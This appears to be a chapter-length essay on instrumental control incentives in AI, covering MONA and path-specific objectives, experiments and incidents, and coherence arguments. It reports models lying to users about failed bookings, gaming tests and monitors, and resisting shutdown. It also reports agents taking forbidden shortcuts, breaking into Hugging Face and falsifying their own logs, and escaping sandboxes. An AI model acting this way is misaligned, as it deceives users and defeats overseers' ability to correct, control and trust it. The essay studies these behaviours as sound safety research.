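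Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that a superintelligent machine would find resources on Earth that take little effort to gain. A square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and the average square metre also holds about 100 million joules in plants and other living matter. They add that richer supplies in space would not protect Earth, since an agent that gains from both sources will use both, which is a good answer to the claim that space has plenty for everyone. But the energy figures leave out the effort of taking these resources from people who object. The conclusion depends on a machine so powerful that this effort is small, and the model assumes such a machine without showing how one would arise. The model also assumes a perfect maximiser, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that a more limited system might never find plans for taking these resources.

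### Rewarding predicted clicks

Designers can make control harder to gain with guards and locks, or they can change the objective so that control doesn't help achieve it. Everitt and colleagues propose the second approach for the recommender that can get more clicks by changing its users' opinions. In their redesign, the recommender is rewarded for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences, instead of for the user's actual clicks. Changing the user's opinions then has no effect on the reward, so the recommender no longer has an instrumental control incentive on those opinions. It still has an incentive to find posts that suit the user's original preferences.

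In the earlier two-post example, if users arrive calm, the redesigned recommender compares calm users' click rates, 0.5 for the plain post and 0.4 for the provoking one, and shows the plain post. The redesign lowers actual clicks from 0.7 per post to 0.5, because the recommender no longer gains clicks by agitating people.

The method fails if the prediction model has learned the effect the designers wanted to exclude. Suppose they train it on old records, in which everyone who saw the provoking post had already become agitated. It will predict 0.7 for that post and 0.5 for the plain one, and the recommender will go back to provoking people. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict clicks on each post as if that post were the only one on offer. Even a good model of someone's original preferences will go out of date as their interests change for reasons unrelated to the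 recommender.

### Ignoring effects through a delicate variable

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, generalise this idea. They call part of the world delicate if it is hard to write down a reward for it and easy to do harm by influencing it on purpose. Political beliefs are an example. Instead of deciding which beliefs are desirable, the designers stop the agent from getting credit for results that it achieves by changing beliefs. They do this in three steps:

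1. Choose a default action, ideally from a policy they trust.
2. Estimate how the delicate variable would develop after the default action.
3. Score every other action as if the delicate variable had developed in that way, while counting the action's remaining effects as usual.

The score for an action $a$ is the expected value of $\mathcal{U}_{a, Z_{\bar a}}$, where $Z$ is the delicate variable and $\bar a$ is the default action. Since $Z_{\bar a}$ doesn't depend on $a$, no action can score better by changing $Z$. The recommender redesign is the special case in which $Z$ stays frozen at its starting value.

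In one illustration, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1. The short path gives 10, but a person is standing on it, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects 10. The path-specific agent scores each route as if the person were still on the path, so it takes the long way and gets 1. If the person ends up in the river for some other reason, it takes the short path. It has no incentive to push the person in or to keep them out.

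The loss isn't always this large. In a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article, three versions of the method all slowed the drift in users' preferences. They caused no meaningful loss of accuracy and added less than 15 per cent to training time.

Preferences still drifted, even under random recommendations, because the simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw. Removing the incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate variable is also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it rarely do harm. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt note that stability is hard to prove, though easy to disprove by example. Their method also requires a causal diagram and usually a simulator, because experiments alone can't isolate these effects over several steps. Designers must also decide which variables are delicate, and if they miss one, the agent can still gain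 by influencing it.

### Approving one step at a time

Gaining control often means accepting a cost now for a benefit later. A training method called MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", removes the later benefit from the calculation. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for the rewards that follow it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, give it credit only for its immediate reward $r^I$ and an approval score $r^A$:

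$$r_{\text{MONA}} = r^I + r^A$$

An overseer sets the approval score by judging how useful the action looks for the rest of the task, without waiting to see what happens. In the break-even model, a delivery attempt has an immediate value of 0.6 coffees, and a round spent getting the key has none. The robot will go for the key only if the overseer's approval makes up that 0.6-coffee difference, however long the shift is.

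Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained this way has no instrumental control incentive on anything after the current step. It still has one on the approval score, so it may gain by making its current action look better than it is.

They tested the method on three tasks in which an agent can cheat by using one step to set up an undeserved reward in a later one. Two of the tasks used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. Both training methods gave it the same rewards for each step, but only ordinary training also credited the first step with the reward from the second.

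**Programming.** The model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second model scored the tests for correctness but had no instructions to check how much of the problem they covered. The team used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, with ten runs per method. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a list-sorting problem, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. The ordinary agent earned more measured reward than the MONA agent but did worse on good tests the researchers had held back. The researchers had told the model to be a bad programmer because it was otherwise too good at these problems for training to improve it. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often a model without that instruction would cheat.

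The model had to summarise a loan application without mentioning nationality, then accept or reject the applicant from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality. In the invented data, cash flow predicted the correct decision 70 per cent of the time and nationality predicted it every time. A correct decision earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one earned −1, so the best possible average without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Over five runs, the MONA agent scored about 0.4. The ordinary agent scored more by writing more negative summaries for applicants of one nationality, which did not set off the monitor. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinary agent's performance fell sharply, while the MONA agent's hardly changed.

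On a four-by-four grid, an agent earned a reward of 1 for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, but the agent could block the camera with one box and then push in both. The agent did this more often as the researchers lengthened the optimisation horizon. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final figures from the original team's neural-network runs. With ordinary training, the agent cheated 91.5 per cent of the time and behaved as intended 7.7 per cent of the time. With MONA, the figures were 0.0 and 99.9 per cent.

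The MONA runs in those figures used approval scores calculated from a policy that already did the task properly. Real designers won't have such a policy. Heath replaced those scores with ones from a trained classifier. The best run showed no cheating, but the agent did what the designers wanted only 11.9 per cent of the time. These were mostly single runs of at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, so the agent may have learned too little to cheat.

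An agent trained with MONA won't learn good strategies that its overseer can't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts at first thought the move was a blunder, so an agent trained on their approval would probably not have learned it. The agent can still outdo its overseer, because recognising a good move is easier than finding one. In 2025 the team thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time and proposed it for much more capable ones.

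It can fail in several ways. Cheating that takes only one step is still rewarded, as when a program lists the expected answer to each test. An agent may also keep a bad habit from before training. And the benefit disappears if information about outcomes leaks into the approval score. When the team based approval in the loan task on the decisions of a frozen copy of the model, the agent again learned to pass on nationality through the tone of its summaries.

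An overseer's own foresight can cause the same leak. Filan (2025), in *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, put this problem to Lindner, one of MONA's designers. Suppose an AI sets up a company, and the overseer correctly predicts large profits but doesn't see that they will come from something shady. The overseer approves, and so rewards the first step of a bad plan. They would not have approved if they had failed to foresee the profits or had known their source. Lindner thought a person would rarely have such partial foresight, but agreed that it could arise if the overseer relied on a prediction market. Some traders might foresee the profits, and the overseer couldn't tell from the price how they would come about.

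### Rivals, trade and dependence

Other agents can change how valuable control is, as well as what an agent must give up to gain it. Suppose that if the first robot doesn't take the key, a second robot will take it and lock the door, cutting the first robot's success rate to 0.3. Taking the key is then worthwhile when $0.9(T-2) > 0.3T$, so the break-even point falls from six rounds to three. The same calculation holds even if the door has always been open so far, so a variable that is already as the agent wants it may still be worth controlling if another agent could change it.

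If both robots can go for the key, and each has an even chance when both try, the first robot's expected coffees over ten rounds are:

| | Rival leaves the key | Rival goes for the key |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot leaves the key** | 6 | 3 |
| **Robot goes for the key** | 7.2 | 4.8 |

Each robot does better by going for the key, whatever the other does, so both go for it and expect 4.8 coffees each. They would have had 6 each if both had left it alone. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A robot that holds back expects fewer than 4.8 coffees unless something makes the other hold back too.

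Trade, by contrast, makes taking the key less worthwhile. Suppose the caretaker will open the door on request in return for one coffee in five. The robot then succeeds with probability 0.9 from the first round and keeps an average of 0.72 coffees per round. If taking the key carries no risk, the robot does better by taking it in a shift longer than ten rounds, but not in a shorter one. If taking the key carries a 20 per cent risk of ending the shift, it is not worthwhile in a shift of any length. Similarly, in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, an agent trades with people only as long as it gains more by trade than by force. They therefore reject the argument that intelligent machines will become ethical because cooperation is useful, except for machines that are not much more powerful than humanity as a whole.

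Taking control can be pointless for an agent when it depends on the person it would take control from. If the caretaker also refills the coffee machine and would stop doing so after losing her key, the robot's success rate might fall to 0.5 even with the door open. Taking the key would then never be worthwhile. This protects the caretaker only while the robot depends on her, and the robot has a reason to learn to refill the machine itself.

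An agent that needs people may still gain by controlling what they decide. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) applies this to people's power to override a machine. If an agent treats its objective as settled and sees no value in correction, it benefits from a lower chance of being overridden, but it has an incentive to act only if the benefits of some available action outweigh its drawbacks. The agent could attack people, comply so well that nobody wants to intervene, make itself indispensable, or influence the people in charge. The option with the smallest drawbacks for the agent may harm nobody.

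For this reason Clark doubts that caring about human welfare would be enough to protect the override. Suppose an agent maximises the total welfare of a million people, all equally well off, and ten of them can override it. Even if manipulating those ten destroyed all their welfare, the total would fall by only one part in 100,000, which a small gain elsewhere would outweigh. But if the agent expects the ten to catch its mistakes, manipulating them would also mean losing the benefit of their corrections across everything it does. As in the off-switch game, uncertainty about the objective can give an agent reason to leave people in control.

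## What trained AI systems and firms have been seen to do

Agents that depend on people's approval can gain by influencing how people give it. Developers create this situation when they train a language model, a program that writes text, with good user ratings as its objective.

### Control over the people who give the score

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what training on user feedback does to a small chatbot that had already been through safety training. Other language models played the users. In each round, the chatbot talked to these users, who rated conversations with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers then trained it to produce more conversations like those that got a thumbs up.

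In one setting, a user asks the chatbot to book a trip, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Admitting the failure tends to earn the chatbot a bad rating. Within a few rounds of training, it learned to tell users that the booking had gone through, or to talk them out of travelling. In another setting, a user is wondering whether to do something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. The researchers designed the simulated users to enjoy it if they went ahead, which could lead them to rate the chatbot's later replies more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and far more users went ahead.

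The chatbot's advice affected the rating through the user's choice, just as the post affected the click through the user's mood in the recommender example. Influence over that choice was useful for earning good ratings, the reward gave the chatbot an incentive to use it, and the chatbot had more of it after training. The evidence that the chatbot tried to influence the choice is weaker. Training reinforced whatever replies earned good ratings, so the chatbot could have picked up a persuasive habit without working out what the habit was for. When the researchers had a trained model write out its reasoning, it almost always defended harmful advice as good for the user. They warn that such reasoning may not reflect what produces a reply.

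In a third setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to take drugs or steal, and rated it highly if it approved. This setting hardly involved changing the users. The chatbot learned to approve. When only 2 per cent of users rated approval highly, it learned to encourage those users and give the others appropriate advice. It scored the same as the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxicity.

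The researchers also used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying but learned to steer users away from booking, which the filter often missed. The chatbot could still get good ratings another way, as with the proxy variables that Carey and colleagues warned about.

These results don't show how often ordinary training has such effects, because the researchers decided how the simulated users would rate, and they call the set-up with harmful choices unrealistic. The study also reveals little about long horizons. Training over as many as ten turns made the chatbot no more harmful than training over one or two, although an agent that plans over more turns should have more to gain from influencing a user. Training over more turns was unstable, so the chatbot may have failed to learn.

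Williams and colleagues also cite earlier evidence of this incentive in recommenders. In a simulation by Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), a learning algorithm polarised users with its early recommendations and then got more reliable clicks by catering to their new views. This suggests that an algorithm can find such a strategy by trial and error if the strategy works. The simulation can't show whether the strategy works on real people.

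### Shutdown in the middle of a task

In 2025, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, put thirteen language models in a situation much like the coffee robot's. They asked each model to solve a series of maths problems. Partway through, the model saw a notice that requesting the next problem would run a script that shut it down. The model could let this happen or interfere with the script and carry on.

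*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) reviews tests in which three of the most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. When the researchers added an instruction to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction reduced its rate to 2 per cent.

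Staying on was clearly useful for finishing the problems, and the models often managed to stay on. Whether they had an incentive to do so depends on what they were supposed to achieve. Disabling the script is the best action if only the maths counts, but not if stopping on request counts for more. The original instructions left this open, and researchers at Google DeepMind argued that the ambiguity explained much of the result. They told three models that shutdown took priority and explained how to comply. All three then complied every time, even when told that a newer model would replace them. They also complied every time when the request came after they had handed in their answers.

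The last result fits LeCun's remark that the robot has no reason to stay on once it has brought the coffee. It is evidence against a strong wish to survive for its own sake, but it is consistent with instrumental convergence, which describes a model keeping itself running because it has work to finish. A model may also disable the shutdown script because it takes the script for an obstacle in a game, so that disabling it looks like the task. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro often wrote that the shutdown notice might be part of the puzzle.

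Thorstad is right that one study of a harmless task can't show what models would do when a catastrophe is at stake. His claim that the problem lies largely with Grok 4 is true only of the runs that included an instruction to allow shutdown. Without that instruction, o3 and GPT-5 resisted about as often as Grok 4.

### When the model can check who is asking

An agent that obeys every request to stop is easy to sabotage, because attackers can hide instructions in the files it reads. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) therefore gave agents a way to check whether a request came from their trusted operator. They took recordings of agents at work on programming and other computer tasks, inserted a request to stop, and asked a model to continue from there. The model could stop, postpone, refuse or ask for a check. Seven models each faced six versions of the request at ten points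 in each of 150 recordings, for a total of 63,000 trials.

Models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of trials on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, and in 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2, a broader set of command-line tasks. In recordings of real developers' conversations with an agent, the rate was 1.4 per cent. These rates are far below those in Palisade's original test, but Biyani and colleagues changed the tasks and models as well as adding the check.

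They also ran the first two sets of tasks without the check. In a further test, also without it, they planted false requests in files and query results. The table gives the Terminal-Bench results:

| Model | Didn't stop, check available | Didn't stop, no check | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
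| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Fable 5, from the AI company Anthropic, ignored 23 per cent of genuine requests that it couldn't check and none that it could. It also ignored all but one of the planted requests. Much of its apparent resistance may therefore be caution about who is asking. Such caution can't fully explain the other models' resistance, because 61 per cent of the failures in the developers' conversations came after the model had checked the request and learned that it was genuine.

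The wording of the request to stop gives some evidence about whether the models respond to the usefulness of finishing. On all three sets of recordings, the rate of non-compliance was lowest when the request said that the team that had asked for the work had cancelled it and wouldn't use the result. In the developers' conversations, this rate was 0.3 per cent, against 2.7 per cent for a plain request to stop. But the rate there was only 0.4 per cent for a human overseer's order to halt, which didn't say that the work had lost its value, so the models were evidently responding to more than the value of finishing.

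These trials test something milder than disabling a switch. The models were offered the options to postpone and refuse, so a model that chose one was using control it already had. In most failures on the two benchmarks, the model kept issuing commands for its task. The researchers recorded these commands without running them, so the benchmark trials show at most an attempt to keep working. Even "attempt" may be too strong, since the model gave no reason in 52 per cent of the failures on SWE-bench.

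### Shortcuts that break the rules

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) presents a benchmark built on the idea that usefulness is easier to study if researchers can switch it on and off. It followed InstrumentalEval, a 2025 benchmark by He and colleagues that tests whether language models pursue instrumental goals. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues consider InstrumentalEval narrow, and they wanted situations closer to ordinary office work.

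Each of their seven tasks has an official route and a shortcut. In one, a team's cloud budget is running out. The model can scale back services and request an extension, or it can take credits from another team without the approval it needs. In another, a machine is about to close down before the model has submitted its analyses, and the model can request more time or tamper with the shutdown controls. The objective is to complete the task, and the variables include standard examples from the theory, such as resources and continued operation. Ten models attempted every task three times under each of eight conditions, or 210 runs per condition. Five of the conditions are especially informative:

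| Rules on the shortcut | Official route | Does the shortcut help? | Runs with the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | Open | Yes | 1.9% |
| Forbidden | Blocked | Yes | 17.6% |
| Vague | Open | Yes | 6.7% |
| Permitted | Open | Yes | 8.1% |
| Permitted | Open | No | 0.5% |

The last two rows differ only in whether the shortcut helps, and models almost never took it when it didn't. This comparison is better evidence that usefulness affects behaviour than a high rate under a single condition would be. Blocking the official route had an even larger effect, because the shortcut was then the only way to finish. Models took the forbidden shortcut no more often when the prompt called the task critical or added existential stakes.

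Even with the official route blocked, the models avoided the shortcut in more than four-fifths of runs. In the budget task, GLM-5.1 covered a 500-credit shortfall from another team's account and wrote that the finance department would sort it out later. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. Because the benchmark can't control every objective a model has learned, GPT-5.5's choice can be read in two ways. It passed up its best action if its objective was only to prevent the shortfall, but it had no incentive to take the credits if its objective included following the rules.

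Across all eight conditions, models took shortcuts in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 per cent. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 took none. In 83 of the 86 cases, the record contained evidence that the model was using the shortcut to get its task done. It had usually tried the official route first, and in 69 cases it had opened the relevant policy or another document setting out the limits. This order of events is evidence that the models were attempting to complete their tasks through the shortcuts, and some of the attempts succeeded.

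Simple changes can make the behaviour less common. In a small follow-up where the official route was blocked, the Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. This fell to 4 of 18 when the researchers added a reminder of the policy, and also to 4 of 18 when they instead gave the models an approved way to report that they were stuck.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Blocked routes also contributed to a much more serious case. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, gives an outside account of the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), based on about 1,300 records of individual agents and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

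The agents were taking a test of hacking ability. Each had to exploit a specified flaw in a practice program, and an automatic scorer would judge the result. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. Agents given these tasks could have reported the problem or accepted a failing score, but many looked for a way to pass anyway. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

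According to METR, the agents' main motive seems to have been to learn how the scorer worked. Stealing the answers mattered less, partly because the agents had already found a way to produce them. They thought the scorer would also check how they had obtained an answer, and hoped that data on Hugging Face would help them get round this check. So they sought control over Hugging Face's computers to get information that would help them control their scores.

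As METR understands it, OpenAI had never switched on the check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had. They made a huge attempt to gain control that would have been of little or no use to them, because they were wrong about how OpenAI would score them. An observer who knew the real scoring rule and assumed the agents knew it too would not have predicted the attack.

The agents gained access to Hugging Face's servers, but this was an intermediate step. Fooling the scorer mattered most to them, and they had found no general way to do it by 13 July, when the period METR examined ended. They also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7 per cent of the records METR examined contained falsified entries, all small in scale.

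Some agents ran experiments for the group that could ruin their own chances of passing. Many of these volunteers had little to lose, because they believed they had already disqualified themselves by seeing an answer or had almost used up the budget for their task. Agents that recruited others for these experiments openly said that such volunteers had little to lose. Volunteering in these cases could therefore be consistent with an agent caring only about its own score, but METR also found a general inclination to help other agents, which that explanation would leave out.

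These numbers are hard to turn into a rate. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and most never appeared on the message board. Of 533 agents that had been active there for some hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined in. But agents usually found the board because they were already looking for a way to cheat on an impossible task, so they were not a random sample. The investigators also had only six days on OpenAI's premises, could not run new tests on the main model involved, and relied on other AI systems to read most of the records. OpenAI chose which dates they could examine.

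A model that believes it is in a simulation may gain control over a real system while trying only to complete an exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic searched about 481 million records and found no other cases as severe. Most of those records probably offered no chance of a break-in, so dividing four by 481 million would probably understate how often models break in when they have the opportunity.

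### The same sandbox test on three Claude models

Results from one test that Anthropic has run on several of its models suggest that capability alone does not determine how often models seek control. The test places a model in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed computer environment, and records whether the model uses files or credentials from outside it. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 went outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3 per cent and Mythos 5.2, the newest model, in 3.1 per cent.

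Mythos 5.2 is the most capable of the three at this kind of work. When Anthropic tested how many of 1,829 known software flaws the models could find again, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6 per cent and Opus 5.5 found 81.3 per cent. Mythos 5.2 is presumably at least as able as Mythos 5 to get out of a sandbox, but it used that ability less than a tenth as often.

This counts against the view that capability alone determines the tendency. It is compatible with Omohundro's version of the thesis, because developers may have learned to counteract the drives he described. It is also compatible with the view that greater capability would increase the behaviour if training stayed the same. Testing this last view would require models that differ in capability but had the same training, and these three models differ in both.

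Comparisons between developers show no clear pattern either. In Palisade's experiment, the most capable models resisted shutdown most. In the tests by Biyani and colleagues, Qwen 3.8 27B, a fairly small model, had the highest average rate. In the tests by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash took shortcuts about as often as the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro.

A low rate in a test is reassuring only if the model behaves the same way elsewhere. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion that it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Suppose a model suspects a test in nine scenarios out of ten and never leaves the sandbox in those, but leaves in 31 per cent of the rest. Its overall rate is 3.1 per cent. A model that never suspected a test and left in 3.1 per cent of scenarios would have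 the same overall rate, though the two would behave very differently in real use.

Suspicion need not have this effect. A model might behave well whether or not it suspects a test, or it might break rules more freely if it thinks that nothing is real. Researchers can compare scenarios in which the model voices suspicion with those in which it doesn't, but a model may suspect a test without writing so. They can also make the tests more realistic. In Biyani and colleagues' study, outside judges found the developers' conversations much harder to recognise as tests than the benchmark tasks. Yet the rate of non-compliance in the conversations was 1.4 per cent, between the rates on the two benchmarks. These results show no sign of a large hidden tendency towards non-compliance that appears once a test looks real, although the conversations and benchmark tasks differed in other ways too.

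### Firms that depend on each other

In *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik argued that an organisation has to satisfy whoever supplies what it needs. It depends most on a supplier when the resource is important, the supplier can freely decide who gets it, and there are few other sources. Managers try to reduce this dependence or the uncertainty that comes with it, for example by buying the supplier, setting up a joint venture, inviting its executives onto the board or lobbying for favourable laws.

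The theory is similar to instrumental convergence. A secure supply helps a firm whether it wants profit, growth or a quiet life, so we can expect the firm to make some effort to secure its supply even if we don't know its exact objective. But the theory left unclear what happens when one side is much more dependent than the other.

In *Power Imbalance, Mutual Dependence, and Constraint Absorption* (2005), Tiziana Casciaro and Mikolaj Piskorski separated how much two parties depend on each other in total from how unequal their dependence is. If each party's dependence is scored from 0 to 10, two firms at 5 and 5 have a total of 10 and no imbalance, while two firms at 9 and 1 have the same total but an imbalance of 8. They studied mergers and acquisitions across industries among American public companies from 1985 to 2000 and found that mutual dependence made these deals more likely, while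 power imbalance made them less likely.

The second finding makes sense because the firm at 1 already gets good terms from a partner that needs it badly, and a merger would give that advantage away. The firm at 9 has the most to gain from control over its partner, but it may have no way to get the deal. In terms of the four claims, control is useful to the firm at 9, but success depends on a partner with good reason to refuse. Whether it has an incentive even to try depends on the cost of trying and the chance of being accepted.

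Completed mergers don't show how many weaker firms tried to merge and failed. They are also imperfect evidence that firms seek control, because firms that trade heavily with each other may merge to save costs. Still, the study measures what happens when the other party benefits from the dependence and can refuse to end it, which most of the AI experiments leave out. A shutdown script or a tool for transferring credits has no stake in the outcome. A model that needed the consent of someone who benefits from its dependence would face the same obstacle as the weaker firm, however useful control would be to it.

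## When an expected utility model predicts anything

An observer who sees a language model disable its shutdown script, or a firm buy its supplier, may say that the model or firm was maximising expected utility, but could say the same of a rock. A rock lying still maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to lying still and 0 to everything else. If someone kicks the rock, the function can assign 1 to rolling when kicked. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) gives a similar example of a creature that twitches on the ground and whose utility function returns 1 for whatever it in fact does.

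Every behaviour maximises some utility function, including behaviour that isn't goal-directed. So, as the AI researcher Rohin Shah pointed out, learning that a system maximises *some* utility function doesn't show that it has a goal, let alone that it will seek control.

### What a representation theorem proves

The best-known representation theorem, by von Neumann and Morgenstern, concerns preferences over lotteries. It has four axioms:

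- **Completeness:** for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one to the other or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** if X is at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- **Independence:** an agent that prefers X to Y still does so after mixing each with the same chance of Z.
- **Continuity:** if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and another is worse.

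An agent satisfies all four if and only if some utility function exists whose expected value ranks the lotteries as the agent does.

The theorem assumes a list of outcomes, known probabilities, and a ranking of every pair of lotteries over those outcomes, including lotteries the agent will never face. A later theorem by Savage derives the probabilities from the agent's preferences. An observer of a real system, however, sees only a few choices and has to decide what counts as an outcome. If having stayed in place counts as one, the rock qualifies as an expected utility maximiser.

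Nor does the theorem say that real agents satisfy the axioms. For that, people usually turn to an argument about exploitation.

### The argument from exploitation

Omohundro's version of this argument used a traveller who kept driving between three cities. Its general form is:

1. If an agent violates any of the axioms, someone can offer it a series of trades that leads to a sure loss.
2. Advanced AI systems will avoid such losses.
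3. So advanced AI systems will satisfy the axioms and act as if they maximise expected utility.

The standard illustration is a money pump. Suppose a robot prefers tea to coffee, juice to tea, and coffee to juice, each by more than a dollar. It starts with coffee. It pays a dollar to swap the coffee for tea, another to swap the tea for juice, and a third to swap the juice for coffee. It now has coffee again and three dollars less.

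This pump works only on a short-sighted robot. Suppose the robot knows it will get up to three offers, each made only if it accepts the one before. It can predict that it would accept the last one, so accepting the second would leave it with coffee and three dollars less. Declining the second leaves it with tea and one dollar less, which it prefers. So it buys the tea and stops, having paid a dollar for something it values at more than a dollar. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson sets a stricter standard, under which the agent must end up paying for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance what decisions it would face. Meeting this standard takes a more elaborate series of offers.

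The philosopher Adam Bales rejects both premises. Against the first, he points out that nobody has shown that violating continuity exposes an agent to a sure loss. A robot might want to deliver coffee but prefer delivering none to accepting any risk of injuring someone, however small. It would give up a penny to remove a one-in-a-billion risk of injury, and just as much to remove a risk a thousand times smaller. The robot gets something it wants for its penny, even if the trade may look extravagant. Bales thinks a modeller could reasonably keep continuity as a simplifying assumption, as long as nobody mistakes it for a result.

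Against the second premise, he observes that successful organisations can have circular preferences. Suppose a company's board has three members, who rank three plans as follows:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Z | X | Y |
| Bob | X | Y | Z |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

A three-member board can prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, each by two votes to one. Many companies under heavy competitive pressure still decide by majority vote. To exploit the cycle, someone must know about it, have the right things to trade and want to use them. Anyone that determined could also cheat an expected utility maximiser, for instance by lying to it. Removing every inconsistency also uses effort and computing power that could go into other abilities. Bales concludes that the drawbacks of complete immunity to exploitation probably outweigh the benefits.

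He does accept the weaker claim that pressure to perform well pushes systems towards consistency, most strongly in situations they meet often. AI Impacts likewise expects advanced AI to become more coherent until further coherence isn't worth the effort. Training will probably remove the circle in the robot's preferences if it gets the three drink offers every morning and its designers penalise wasted money, but nothing will remove it if the robot gets the offers only once in its life.

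### Preferences with gaps

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley makes a more basic objection to the first premise. People in AI safety often cite "coherence theorems", which supposedly prove that any agent that can't be represented as an expected utility maximiser is liable to choose a strategy that is worse by its own standards than another it could have chosen. Thornley went through the theorems they cite and found that none of them proves this. The complete class theorem comes closest, since it is about such strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. Omohundro's derivation overlooked completeness.

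The completeness axiom is easy to overlook because an agent always has to choose something, even when it neither prefers one option nor is indifferent between them. Thornley's example is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If the agent were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make it prefer the egg. If it still has no preference, it has what Thornley calls a preferential gap. No utility function can represent this, because the album would need the same utility as the egg both with and without the dollar, yet the agent prefers the egg with the dollar to the egg without it. Doubts about the axiom are old. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe--Aumann Representation* (2026) quotes the game theorist Robert Aumann, who called it "perhaps the most questionable" of all the axioms.

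Gaps also seem to expose an agent to a money pump. An agent with the egg and a dollar swaps them for the album, and then swaps the album for the egg alone. Neither swap goes against its preferences, but it has lost a dollar. Thornley's remedy is a policy of never choosing an option that is worse than one the agent turned down earlier. Having given up the egg and the dollar, the agent refuses the egg alone and keeps the album, so it avoids the loss even though it isn't an expected utility maximiser. The policy never requires the agent to act against a preference, provided that its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers.

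Shah replied by proving that if an agent puts a price on every possible swap, and nobody can pump money out of it, its preferences can't form a cycle. He pointed out that this assumes completeness, since an agent with a price for every swap has no gaps in its preferences. Thornley accepted the proof but noted that it rules out only cycles. The two agreed on most of the substance. Shah thinks a case for AI risk needs a separate argument that the system will be goal-directed, and that there are plausible arguments for this.

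The strongest defence of completeness is that gaps waste opportunities even when nobody exploits them. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and David Lorell treat an agent with gaps as a committee whose members can each veto a trade. They imagine themselves sharing a pizza, with these utilities for three of the toppings:

| | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
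| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |

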